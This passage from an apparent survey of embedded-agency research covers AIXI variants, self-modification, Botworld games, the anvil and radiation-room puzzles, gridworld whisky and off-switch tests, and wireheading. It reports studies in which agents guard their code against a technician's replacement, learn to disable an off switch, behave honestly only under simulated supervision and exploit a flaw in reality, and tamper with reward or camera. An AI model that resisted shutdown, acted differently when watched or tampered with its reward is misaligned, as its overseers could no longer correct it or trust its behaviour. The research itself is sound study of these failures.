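Agents that don't rely on proofs can still have some of these problems. Fallenstein and Soares point to a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that avoids the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs, but falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. This suggests that the trouble comes from trusting one's own future reasoning and not only from formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect advanced AIs to use it when they need to be very confident about source code.

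Marking the actions that modify the agent would not remove the obstacle, because the agent already knows that it is installing a new version and can read all of the new code. It lacks a proof that the new version's conclusions will be true. It lacks the same proof about its own future conclusions when it does not modify itself, and the procrastinating agent fails without changing its program.

### When the world reads the program

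The proof for realistic agents also depends on modification-independence, which fails if the world can respond to the agent's code. Orseau and Ring use their 2011 model, in which the environment can read that code, to examine an offer called the simpleton gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes the offer as a higher reward than the agent could get any other way, available only if the agent turns itself into something that can only take a default action. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the agent in this model changes its program but not the hardware that runs it, so accepting the offer leaves a working machine with a trivial program.

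Suppose the chess agent can earn a total reward of 6 by playing honestly. The environment offers it a reward of 1 at each of the nine later steps if it uses its present turn to become a simpleton. Accepting is worth 9 in total, so an agent that believes the offer and maximises expected reward should accept.

The agent may be wrong about the offer, in which case, according to LessWrong, the payoff could be very low. If the simpleton gets no special reward and earns nothing by its own play, a realistic agent values accepting at 9p, where p is the probability that the offer is genuine, and accepts only if p is above two-thirds. An ignorant agent imagines that it will keep playing well after the rewrite, so it thinks a false offer would lose it only a turn and leave it with 5.4. It therefore accepts if p is above one-sixth. When p is one-half, the ignorant agent expects 7.2 from accepting, but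 the true figure is 4.5. A hedonistic agent that had no way to rewrite its utility function would make the same mistake, because it also predicts that its present policy will continue.

Whether an agent accepts also depends on whether the offer gives it something it values. Orseau and Ring compare reinforcement-learning, goal-seeking, predictive and knowledge-seeking agents. A reinforcement-learning agent has a reason to accept if it is offered reward, as does a goal-seeking agent if the environment will achieve its goal for it. An agent that values correct predictions could gain if becoming a simpleton made its observations perfectly regular. A knowledge-seeking agent values none of these things. Orseau told Muehlhauser that such an agent gives no value to a trap in which it observes the same thing whatever it does. But he also said that the 2011 version could mistake noise for information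 and stare at a detuned television forever, so a promise of endless noise might tempt it.

In the gambit, an agent that kept its original policy could copy the simpleton's moves, but it would not receive the reward, since the reward depends on which program the agent runs. The proof for realistic agents fails here because it requires the agent to receive the same percepts whether or not it keeps its original policy.

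### The robot that has to show its code

Researchers built a game of this kind in Botworld, a simulated grid where each robot carries a computer whose memory other robots can inspect. The player's robot starts on its home square with cargo worth $1. A trader on the next square has cargo worth $100 and is willing to swap. The trader can't simulate the robot's whole program to find out whether it will hand over its cargo, so it checks only the first eight registers of the robot's memory. These must hold a simple program that will drop the robot's cargo on the next turn and do nothing else.

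The game lasts five turns. To win, the robot moves next to the trader, loads the required program, drops its cargo as the trader does the same, picks up the trader's cargo, and goes home. It can store its usual program in other registers and return to it after the swap.

AIXItl, a version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, can't win the game however often it plays. It controls the robot through one output register and cannot change the registers that hold its own program. It can choose to drop the cargo on the correct turn, but the trader will already have looked at its memory and refused. In another Botworld game, a robot brings over a valuable item only if the visitor is now running the smallest program that never acts. An AIXI robot that decides to stand still gets nothing, because it is still running AIXI.

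A short program written for the first game wins every time, though the comparison is not entirely fair because the programmer already knew the rules. The game shows only that AIXItl cannot win even after every chance to learn the rules.

Connecting AIXItl's output to its own program registers would let it make the required change, but it might rewrite itself into something useless before learning what the registers do. Another proposal is to run AIXItl on a layer that saves a backup, runs whatever program AIXItl writes, and then restores the backup. That could work with this trader, but a different trader could require the registers holding the backup to be empty. Better knowledge of which actions modify the agent would greatly help the directly connected version, because it could avoid destroying itself while it learned. Knowledge alone would not help the original AIXItl, which has no action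 that changes its program.

A world can respond to what happens inside an agent without reading its code. In a second game, a robot and a partner each get 2 points if both cooperate. If the partner defects, both get 1. The robot can also exploit a cooperative partner, getting 3 points and leaving the partner with none, but working out how takes a lot of computation, which heats the robot. A wary partner defects whenever it detects heat, so the robot should cooperate without doing much computation. AIXItl searches through a vast number of programs before every move, so it runs hot even when it intends to cooperate. The partner then defects, and AIXItl gets 1 point instead of 2.

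In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues consider environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that to do well, an agent usually has to pay attention to whatever determines the environment's responses, which here includes its own behaviour in situations that never arise. Such an environment would treat two programs alike if they would act the same way in every situation, whereas the Botworld trader might accept one and reject the other because they are written differently. Modification-independence excludes both kinds of environment.

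An agent can also lose by being predictable. Orseau told Muehlhauser that when the environment can read and write the agent's memory, deterministic policies cannot always be optimal. Suppose the agent hides a coin in one hand, and an opponent who has read its program guesses which. An agent that chooses by a fixed rule loses every round, but one that uses a random device wins about half. In the standard loop, AIXI never needs to randomize, because the environment can't look inside it.

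### The traveller in the desert

Parfit's hitchhiker shows that an agent can prefer a successor that will act against its present goal when others respond to its policy. A driver will rescue a traveller from the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay once in town. Suppose the traveller values rescue at 100, the payment costs 1, and the driver predicts perfectly. A traveller that would pay gets 99, while one that would keep the money stays in the desert with 0.

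The driver doesn't have to be nearly that accurate. If the driver's prediction is correct with probability q, a traveller that will pay expects 99q, and one that won't expects 100(1 − q). Paying is better if q is above 100/199, or just over one-half. If the driver is right nine times out of ten, the paying policy is worth 89.1 and the other is worth 10.

A realistic agent that understands the driver will therefore install the paying policy before the driver looks. This contradicts the theorem's conclusion, because in town the agent loses 1 point that it would have kept under its original policy. Installing the new policy is still the best choice by the agent's original goal, because the agent would not have reached town without it.

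The change also has to last. If the new policy lets the traveller rewrite itself again in town whenever that would bring in more money, the traveller will go back to keeping the money, and a driver who foresees this will drive past. So the traveller has to give up some of its freedom to act on its present goal later, which an agent in the 2016 model never has a reason to do.

This traveller benefits from knowing which actions modify it, but it also needs to know what the driver can detect and how accurately, just as the chess agent needs to know whether the simpleton's reward is genuine. With that knowledge, the traveller can avoid useless changes and make the one that saves its life. But it will still change its policy, and an agent that knows less about how to rewrite itself may do so less often. A traveller whose policy from the start was to pay could get the same ride without changing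 anything.

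## Can an agent learn which of its actions change it?

As a next step, Everitt and colleagues called for an agent that learns what its actions will do to it, instead of knowing from the start. In easy cases, an agent could learn this by trial and error. The delivery robot in the building with forty terminals could type a harmless change into one terminal after another, such as an instruction to blink a lamp after the next load. It would need about twenty tries on average to find the terminal that holds its own code.

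This works because the robot can see the result and undo it. The rover can't test a ruinous collision this way, because the collision would leave it unable to use what it learned. Other changes leave the agent running but unaware of them. If a flipped bit makes the robot count every parcel as delivered, it will find nothing wrong when it checks itself.

Even an agent that survives with perfect records may draw the wrong conclusion from them. The standard loop treats actions as free inputs, so an agent built on it learns what follows from each action but cannot represent the possibility that something has interfered with how it picks actions.

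### The anvil

The anvil problem is a well-known puzzle about whether AIXI would destroy its own computer. Suppose an anvil hangs by a rope over the computer, and AIXI controls an arm that can cut the rope and would gain a small reward for doing so. AIXI predicts what it will observe after the cut by using programs that turn actions into percepts. Some of these programs predict that the camera will show the anvil falling and then keep showing the room, while others predict that the percepts will stop.

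AIXI can at least represent that second outcome. Wyeth and Hutter explain that the probabilities in beliefs of this kind often add up to less than one, because the interaction may end. But so far every action has led to another percept, so AIXI's history fits both groups of programs. A program with a special rule about the anvil is longer and therefore starts with a lower weight, so AIXI will probably cut the rope.

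A common reply is that AIXI could learn caution from smaller injuries. Suppose it drops a hammer on its camera and half the picture goes dark, then drops a wrench on its arm and the arm stops lifting. A program that describes cameras, arms and computers as objects that falling metal can break may then be shorter than one with a separate rule for each accident. That program would also predict that dropping the anvil on AIXI's computer will end its percepts. AIXI could reach the same conclusion after watching an anvil crush another computer.

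The reply is convincing for the anvil, provided AIXI first has small accidents that resemble the large one. It also relies on each injury affecting what AIXI observes or what its commands achieve, and an injury to the process that picks the commands may do neither.

### The radiation room

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes such an injury, using an example that Samuel Alexander suggested. A robot has to clean up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its computer and make it misbehave. Wyeth expects AIXI to keep going back into such a room, each time planning to behave properly.

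More experience would not help. Suppose removing a barrel from the room is worth 10 and working outside is worth 4. Inside the room, the robot picks up the barrel only one time in five and otherwise wanders about and gets nothing, so going in is worth 2 on average. After 100 visits, AIXI has recorded picking up the barrel 20 times and getting 10 each time, and turning away 80 times and getting nothing. It correctly concludes that picking up the barrel is worth 10. Since it assumes it will choose the best action at every later step, it values the next visit at 10 and goes in again.

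Wyeth and Hutter devised a repair that Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. At every step, the agent recalculates which actions it would have chosen in the past and uses those in place of the actions that the robot performed. Its records then show that it chose to pick up the barrel 100 times and that the robot wandered off on 80 of those occasions. From these records, AIXI can learn in the ordinary way that its controls are unreliable in the room, so it stays outside. The repair works for temporary faults, because the original program has to be running correctly again to do the recalculation. If the radiation had permanently replaced the program, the new program would do the recalculation instead.

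Wyeth thinks AIXI copes better with puzzles in which heavy computation heats up the agent's hardware and makes it lose a prize. A practical approximation of AIXI that controls which computations it runs could learn which of them produce heat. One without that control could still learn to predict that it will heat up. Wyeth thinks these puzzles become hard only if the heat makes the agent take actions it didn't intend.

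### Predicting actions as well as percepts

An obvious remedy is to stop treating actions as free inputs. Wyeth and Hutter analyse a version of this called joint AIXI, which looks for programs that would generate the whole history, including its own actions. Such a program can describe a world in which radiation scrambles the robot's actions.

The change makes the agent's own actions evidence. Suppose two programs have equal weight. One describes a robot with working controls and gives a probability of 0.9 to the action the agent has just taken. The other describes scrambled controls and gives that action a probability of 0.3. Joint AIXI raises the weight of the first program to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. Ordinary AIXI leaves both weights at 0.5 because its programs don't predict actions.

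AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its programs can generate, so no program in the collection produces joint AIXI's behaviour. The usual guarantee that a learner's predictions will become accurate requires the truth to be among its hypotheses, so it doesn't apply here. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

They prove that joint AIXI's beliefs can then fail even in a very simple world, where the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and the next percept repeats it. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes permanently confident of this rule. Its probability that the percept will match the action keeps falling below some fixed level short of certainty. If that level were 90 per cent, then after 44 such drops the agent would have given the whole sequence of percepts a probability of less than 1 per cent, and this probability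 keeps shrinking towards zero. Under ordinary AIXI's beliefs, the probability of the whole sequence never falls below a fixed positive level, because one of the programs copies the action.

Rescaling the agent's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1 removes this failure. They can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop without producing another symbol. If the agent gives 0.6 to a 1 and 0.1 to a 0, it divides both by 0.7 to get about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this correction the agent learns to predict any deterministic environment that its programs can describe, whatever the actions. They doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but that is an open problem.

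It is also an open question whether joint AIXI would ever take the actions that mislead it. Its own policy would choose its actions, and may never produce a sequence like the adversary's. So nobody knows whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

Joint AIXI might go back into the radiation room even if it learned perfectly, because it plans as AIXI does, by assuming that it will pick the best action at every later step. Its programs may predict that the robot will wander off, but when it plans, it replaces that prediction with the action it would prefer.

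### Planning one step at a time

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives up that assumption. It has separate beliefs about its environment and its own policy, and updates its beliefs about its policy as it observes its own actions. At each step it picks the action with the highest expected total, using those beliefs to predict everything it will do afterwards. In the radiation room, it would come to expect to pick up the barrel one time in five. It would then value going in at 2, so it would work outside for 4 instead.

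Self-AIXI can predict itself reliably only if its real policy is among the policies it considers. This condition is hard to meet because a program that can predict itself can also do the opposite of what it predicts, just as a program can do the opposite of what an automatic check for improvements predicts.

Reflective oracles avoid the contradiction by answering some questions at random. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output a 1, then does the opposite of the answer. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs a 1 half the time, which is consistent with either answer. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues,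 2025) uses such oracles to construct a self-predicting agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent. An ordinary computer can approximate the construction ever more closely, but it can't determine how close it is. The theory still assumes that the agent has unlimited computation, so it is of little use for understanding an agent that rewrites itself to think faster.

Wyeth combines a reflective oracle with one-step planning and a single set of beliefs about actions and percepts. This agent learns to predict its own corrupted behaviour correctly if the environment, the policy and the corruption are all computable with the oracle's help. If the corruption also leaves every action at least a small chance of happening, the agent learns the true value of each action and picks a nearly optimal one.

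Self-AIXI's two sets of beliefs start out independent, which is why Meulemans and colleagues still count it as a decoupled agent. Their own agents have beliefs about whole universes that contain the agent, so evidence about the world can also be evidence about the agent. Such an agent expects similar agents to behave similarly. If it watched a robot of its own model go haywire in the radiation room, it could infer that the same would happen to it. It could thus learn about a dangerous change without undergoing it, but only if another agent had already undergone it. Wyeth shows that with reflective oracles the two kinds of belief differ by at most a constant factor, so Self-AIXI could learn the connection too, though it wouldn't start with it.

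### Sink or swim

An agent that can doubt its future behaviour may also doubt it when it shouldn't. Wyeth gives an example, suggested by another researcher, of an agent on an island that would like to reach a better one. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 5, the other island 8 and drowning 0. The agent should jump in if it is more than 62.5 per cent sure that it will swim. If it starts out 50 per cent sure, it values jumping at 4 and stays. Because it never jumps, it never learns that it would have swum.

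AIXI would jump, because it assumes it will choose to swim. This assumption gives the right answer here, but it also sends AIXI back into the radiation room. Wyeth suspects this trade-off is inherent. He offered a theorem that an agent confident enough in its own way of choosing would act almost optimally, but he later found a gap in the proof and now doubts the theorem as stated.

The original proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal has a related weakness. Wyeth objects that one of its assumptions amounts to the agent knowing it would swim even though it has never jumped. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove without such assumptions that a version of Self-AIXI with random exploration comes within any chosen margin of optimal in the long run. They prove the same for their own agent, which predicts its future rewards directly, without modelling the environment, and takes a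 random action a small fraction of the time. On the island, such an agent would sooner or later jump into the water at random and learn that it swims.

An agent can also cut the rope while exploring at random. If it explores one step in a hundred and has ten actions, it takes each of them by chance about once in a thousand steps. With the anvil overhead, it has about a 63 per cent chance of cutting the rope this way within its first thousand steps. Kim and Lee's result doesn't rule this out, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current situation onwards. An agent stuck with zero reward forever meets that standard, since no policy could do better from there.

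### Whisky and gold

Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) tested learning programs on a much simpler case in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. One of the small grid environments they built contains a flask of whisky and a piece of gold. The agent moves one square at a time and loses 1 point per step. Reaching the gold earns 50 points and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 100 steps. Stepping onto the flask earns 5 points but raises the agent's exploration rate, the fraction of its moves that it makes at random, to 0.9.

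The safe route around the flask takes six steps and earns 50 − 6 = 44. If the direct route takes four steps, an agent that drank the whisky and still walked straight would earn 50 + 5 − 4 = 51. An agent that mostly stumbles after drinking earns much less.

The test removes two of the obstacles to learning about self-modification. The agent starts each episode sober, so no mistake is permanent, and its observations include whether it has drunk the whisky, so it can see the change. It only has to learn that it won't carry out its plans when drunk.

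Leike and colleagues trained a program called Rainbow for a million steps, using two learning rules. It learned to drink the whisky with a form of Q-learning, and to walk around the flask with a rule called Sarsa. The test did not apply to another of their programs, A2C, because it has no exploration rate of this kind.

Both rules estimate the value of a move by adding the reward it brings to an estimate of what will follow:

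Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the new situation. Q-learning uses the value of the best move available in s′, while Sarsa uses the value of a′, the move the agent actually makes next. Suppose that after drinking, a straight walk to the gold would earn 47 more points and a drunken one would earn 20 on average. The step onto the flask brings 5 − 1 = 4 points. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values that step at 51 and Sarsa at 24, compared with 44 for the safe route.

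Like AIXI in the radiation room and the ignorant agent, Q-learning predicts its future using a policy that it will no longer be following. It may learn exactly where each move leads, but it values the whisky as though it will make the best moves after drinking it. When Leike and colleagues had Rainbow count the rewards from three actual steps before adding its estimate of later rewards, it soon learned to avoid the whisky.

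They attributed the difference to a standard distinction between learning methods. On-policy methods such as Sarsa learn the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including its random moves, whereas off-policy methods such as Q-learning learn the value of an ideal policy while the agent follows a different one.

### Whisky and the off switch

A later replication, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021), showed that this division is not the deciding factor. It used a smaller grid, four squares by two. The agent's policy picks each move, but after the agent drinks the whisky, the environment replaces nine moves in ten with a random one, usually away from the gold. The move the agent picks can therefore differ from the move it makes, so there are two ways to apply Sarsa, both on-policy. Virtual Sarsa uses the move picked, and Empirical Sarsa uses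 the move made.

They also ran the algorithms on another of the 2017 grids, in which a square in a corridor has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can prevent this by pressing a button first, but its designers don't want it to.

| Algorithm | How it values what comes next | Drinks the whisky? | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best move available | Yes | No |
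| Virtual Sarsa | By the move its policy picks | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | By the move it actually makes | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | By the total reward of whole policies | No | Yes |

Langlois and Everitt prove that if a Q-learning agent keeps trying every move in every situation, it ends up with the best policy for a world in which nothing interferes with its moves. It therefore can't learn to avoid damaging itself in this way, however long it trains. Leike and colleagues had suggested that problems like the whisky tend to correct themselves, because an agent that overcomes them earns more reward. But a Q-learning agent never learns to stop drinking, even though it would earn more reward if it did.

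Every algorithm in the table gets one test right and the other wrong. An algorithm that takes interference into account avoids the whisky, but it also learns to stop people from switching it off. Langlois and Everitt point out that one algorithm could pass both tests if its designers recorded the two kinds of interference differently. For the whisky, they could record the move the agent picked. Q-learning would then treat the stumbling as part of the environment, like a slippery floor, and learn to avoid the flask. For the off switch, they could record the move the agent actually made. Hardened AIXI uses the first method when it recalculates its past choices. In both cases, the designers decide what the agent learns to treat as a fact about the world.

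An algorithm that fully learns how its actions get changed may learn more than its designers want. In a third experiment, Langlois and Everitt's agents chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. Doing the task honestly earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw earned 1 point more in either setting. If an agent chose reality, a supervisor first checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw everywhere and kept losing 3 points. The evolution strategy, which treats the set-up as a black box and keeps the policies that score best, learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, which earned it 3 points.

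### Language models and the flask

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, later gave the whisky test to two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, telling them only that the flask was an item worth 5 points. With a fixed prompt, both models drank in all the final episodes and scored about 1 point instead of 44. Asking them to reason step by step made no difference. Agents that instead reviewed their results after every three episodes and wrote advice for their next attempts learned to avoid the flask after one round, even when the only feedback was their reward.

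Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, report that four models nearly solve the test without training, with average scores from 43.8 to 47.9. If the safe route scores 44 in their version too, an average of 47.9 means that the model often drank the whisky and still walked almost straight to the gold. That would be very unlikely if nine in ten of its later moves were random, so the whisky may not have affected the model's moves as Leike and colleagues intended. A language model has no exploration rate for the whisky to raise, so the test works only if the environment randomizes the model's moves after it drinks.

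Gallego's agents learned quickly, but conditions were favourable because the whisky scrambled only their moves, not the model that reviewed the episodes, and its effects didn't carry over between attempts. A change to the model itself could also have affected the review.

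## Can a model do without marking those actions?

The whisky in these tests could change the agent's moves, but nothing in the grid could change its program, which ran outside the grid. In the 2016 model, too, the program changes only when the agent names a new policy as part of its action. A modeller can instead store the program in the environment, where a rock, a technician or the agent's own fingers can change it. The agent then needs no special actions for changing itself, because its ordinary actions on the environment can also change its program.

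### An agent that guards its code

Ring and Orseau began with the agent's senses. They gave it a "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and the agent's inputs and runs any program the agent sends it. A chess agent could use the box to replace every reward with 1. At this stage nothing can damage the agent, so deluding itself puts it in no danger. If r is the average reward it could earn without the box, a reward-seeking agent will start using the box, at the latest, once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box existing. For a chess agent that earns an average reward of 0.6 per step, this threshold is about 71 per cent.

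Ring and Orseau then moved the agent's code into the environment, which can read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast machine outside the environment runs whatever code it finds there. They compared the reward-seeking agent with a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 if it isn't. They argue that the two behave identically if the environment can replace the agent's program only with a simpleton that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0, if the box can fake the reward while letting true information about the world through, and if the agent already knows how its environment works.

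Under these conditions, an intact agent gets 1 at every step and a simpleton gets 0, so the total reward is the number of steps for which the original code survives. Suppose the chess agent cares about the next 100 steps, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a technician will replace its program halfway through. The agent would lose 50 points if replaced, so its expected loss is 5 points. Since the box supplies a perfect reward whatever happens on the board, the agent can use all its moves to keep the technician out. It does this even though its utility function refers only to reward, not to its code.

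Ring and Orseau argue for this but don't fully prove it. The simpleton matters to their argument because, if the technician's program would also keep the box at 1, the chess agent would lose nothing by being replaced and would have no reason to prevent it.

The wish to survive can also make an agent timid. In another of their environments, a certain action deletes the survival agent's program for one step, and then the environment restores it. Once the agent is confident enough of this pattern, it never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless.

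Agents with other goals guard their code for other reasons. A knowledge-seeking agent has reason to stay intact, since it would learn nothing as a simpleton, but it must also observe the world. The box is little use to it because it already knows what it told the box to show. A prediction-seeking agent is worse off. It can get perfect scores by having the box show something predictable, but then it can't see threats to its code.

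Orseau and Ring found that even when the environment can alter only an agent's memory, the agent can hardly get a guarantee that its memories are trustworthy, even with infinite computing power. It can check whether it would have taken the actions in its records, but a good forgery would pass this check. Hibbard suggests in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that an agent could keep cryptographic keys in a small secure memory and use them to check the rest of its memory, which would give it a reason to protect the secure part.

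### When the environment chooses the next policy

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring did away with separate actions for self-modification. They started from their model of a policy that outputs an action and the next policy within fixed limits on time and memory. AIXI looks for the best action at every step, which would take forever on a real machine, but Orseau and Ring ask which program to install at the start. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had similarly asked which program would do best on a given machine, if the program gets perhaps a hundredth of a second per step and a default action follows whenever it hasn't finished.

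They then put the agent's code and memory in the environment, and call the result a space-embedded agent. The agent only proposes its next policy, and the environment determines which policy it actually gets:

V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(π′) Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h, π′) [γₜu(h′) + V(πₜ₊₁, h′)]

Here πₜ is the current policy, π′ is its proposal, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy the environment returns. The history is h before this step and h′ after it. The function ρ gives the probability of each policy the environment might return, u scores the history, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The sums run over all possible proposals and replies.

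The formula needs no separate symbols for actions and observations, because a policy here includes the agent's memory. To lift its arm, a robot writes the motor command into its proposal. The environment reads the command, moves the arm, and writes the next camera image into the policy it returns. That policy is the robot's proposal plus the new image if nothing goes wrong, but it may be quite different if a rock has just hit the computer.

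Such an agent can in principle predict that people will update its code, for instance to give it new sensors. Orseau and Ring say that AIXI and the Gödel machine cannot do this, although someone could design a Gödel machine to accept outside proposals that come with a proof.

Exposing the code also means that no reward-seeking agent can do at least as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any such agent, some environment gives that exact program a reward of 0 forever and gives every other program a reward of 1.

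### When the environment also runs the agent

A space-embedded agent still has the free use of an unlimited computer. It could do centuries of calculation between two ticks of the world's clock. Orseau and Ring's next model, the space-time-embedded agent, has no outside computer. The environment runs the agent's program in the same way that it does everything else, much as the laws of physics govern a robot's processor. Working out a proposal and returning a policy then become two stages of one process, which they merge:

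V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜu(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The value of what has happened so far is a weighted average over every state the agent could be in next. Each state contributes the discounted score of reaching it plus the value of everything that may follow, weighted by the probability that the world produces that state. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among all programs of at most l bits.

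The limit l is the number of bits that the programmers are prepared to write. It applies only at the start, so the program can grow later. The formula doesn't need a limit on computing time, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets.

In the standard loop, the agent picks the action with the highest total, but this formula maximizes only over initial programs. Orseau and Ring accept that "genuine choice" therefore belongs only to whatever sets the initial program, such as the programmers, who are also part of the environment. The robot may still compare options as it runs, but those comparisons are among the events ρ predicts. The robot also does not have to contain the utility function that determines its value.

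One of Orseau and Ring's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule according to the state of their neighbours. If l is 10,000, the programmers can set the cells in a square of 100 by 100. The square contains a pattern that Orseau and Ring call the agent's heart, and the utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy it. The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, perhaps because it also contains machinery that detects gliders and avoids them. The agent and its surroundings are all made of cells that follow the same rule, so nobody has to specify which changes are actions on the agent and which are actions on the world.

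The heart may drift out of its original square, and the rest of the pattern may mix with its surroundings. Orseau and Ring therefore warn that the symbol πₜ can mislead after the start. It can simply denote whichever part of the environment the utility function scores, which could be the whole grid.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also treats the environment as a computation that simulates the agent, but it keeps the agent's inputs and outputs. It uses them to describe how capable the agent is relative to the environment.

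### The robot at the terminal, without a special action

For the robot that patches its own code, π₁ is the state of its memory before it types anything. The function ρ covers everything from the voltage in the finger motor to the next time the file is loaded. It works the same way when the robot types a letter to a friend. The robot's memory changes at every step in both cases, so the values would be the same whether we called every step a self-modification or none of them.

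Suppose a robot's programmers can install one of two programs. The first never touches its own code and earns 0.6 a step, which is worth 6 with a discount factor of 0.9. The second spends three steps typing a patch, earning nothing, and then earns 1 a step. If the patch always worked, the second program would be worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. A 1 in 10 chance of a typing error that wrecks the robot reduces this to 6.56, which is still better than 6. But if there is also a 1 in 10 chance that a technician will read a successful patch and unplug the robot at once, the value falls to 5.90, and the programmers should install the first program.

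The 2016 model leaves out the typing time, the errors and the technician's response. In terms of ρ, it describes a world in which any program the agent names will run next, and the choice of program changes nothing else.

In the new framework, however, the robot doesn't have to make the calculation. A program that typed the patch without understanding it would have the same value as one that understood it, as long as both led to the same later states. The formula can therefore rank programs that rewrite themselves, but it doesn't determine whether any of them would aim to do so.

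### Does the framework assume too little?

The chances in that example are made up, because the formula doesn't supply any. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* makes this its main criticism. AIXI has a rule for getting its probabilities from what it observes, but Orseau and Ring make no assumption about what their agent observes, so they have no corresponding rule for ρ. Hibbard admires the framework's generality but concludes that it can't be the basis of a solution. Orseau and Ring themselves write that they "greatly lack insight into ρ". For their simpler model, they suggest starting from a universal prior and biasing it with whatever people know about the world, but they don't work out how.

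To Wyeth and Hutter, the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Their doubt seems justified, since an environment can reward one exact program and no other, which makes almost any initial program best for some choice of ρ. The formula alone therefore rules out almost no behaviour. The theorem about realistic agents rules out much more, but only by making strong assumptions.

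Orseau and Ring also accept that their framework may be a step backward for AI with narrow tasks, because it hides the loop of actions and observations, which makes the agent's actions harder to reason about.

The case for the framework is that it removes plainly false assumptions. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) lists three assumptions of AIXI that the framework was meant to replace: perfect memory, giant amounts of computation and the inability to modify oneself. The framework also lets us ask what it means for an agent to die, or what sort of world would have produced the agent. And it lets us check simpler models, because each can be restated as a claim about ρ and compared with a real machine.

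Hibbard's own proposal keeps actions and observations but doesn't mark any actions as self-modifications. He points out that an agent can't work out in advance what it would do with more memory, because simulating a larger version of itself would take resources it doesn't have. His agent instead calculates how much utility followed each point in its history, records these totals alongside its other observations, and learns to predict them. If adding memory has usually led to higher totals, the agent will learn to predict higher totals from adding it again. It learns this the same way it learns about its other actions, though it can only learn from changes that left it able to keep records.

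### Embedding one part at a time

Because full embedding has proved so confusing, *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) exposes AIXI's parts to its actions gradually. The paper calls an agent dualistic if its actions can directly affect only the state of the world, and partially embedded if they can also affect something else, such as the agent's reward or beliefs. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that gets more reward when there is less dirt.

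| What the action changes | What the robot might do | When this could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrite the stored reward with the highest possible number | However the reward is calculated |
| Reward function | Make every state of the room earn the maximum | However the reward is calculated |
| Observation | Feed itself pictures of a clean room | If the reward depends on what it observes |
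| Observation function | Alter its camera so that every room looks clean | If the reward depends on what it observes |
| Belief | Edit its record of how dirty the room is | If the reward depends on what it believes |
| Rule for updating beliefs | Treat everything it sees as evidence of a clean room | If the reward depends on what it believes |

If the reward depended on the true state of the room, the robot would gain nothing by fooling its camera. In practice, a reward has to depend on some observation of the room, so the robot may earn a high reward by covering its camera. Hibbard suggested basing the reward on the agent's model of the world, because a robot that covers its camera doesn't believe the dirt has gone. Majha and colleagues reply that the robot must store its beliefs somewhere too, and may learn to edit them.

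Simulations tested the first four kinds of tampering, but not the two that involve beliefs. An agent that approximates AIXI explored a grid between 7 and 20 squares wide, looking for a square that dispensed reward. Stepping on one blue square altered the agent's reward signal, reward function, observations or observation function, depending on the version. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the blue square, while those with less computing power sometimes failed to.

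The agent reaches the blue square by the same kind of move as any other, so the simulation doesn't need a special action for self-modification. But the incentive to reach it was enormous. In the version that changed the reward signal, the new reward was about 10¹⁶, so even a one in a trillion chance of getting it would be worth as much as 10,000 points from honest play. The result shows that a capable planner will take such an opportunity, but not how it would weigh a smaller incentive against its ordinary work.

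Majha and colleagues define an agent as vulnerable to wireheading if embedding some of its parts leads it to behave differently from a dualistic agent. They acknowledge that this definition includes some changes people would welcome. A robot that improved how its camera processes images would count, because it would be acting on its observation function rather than on the room.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

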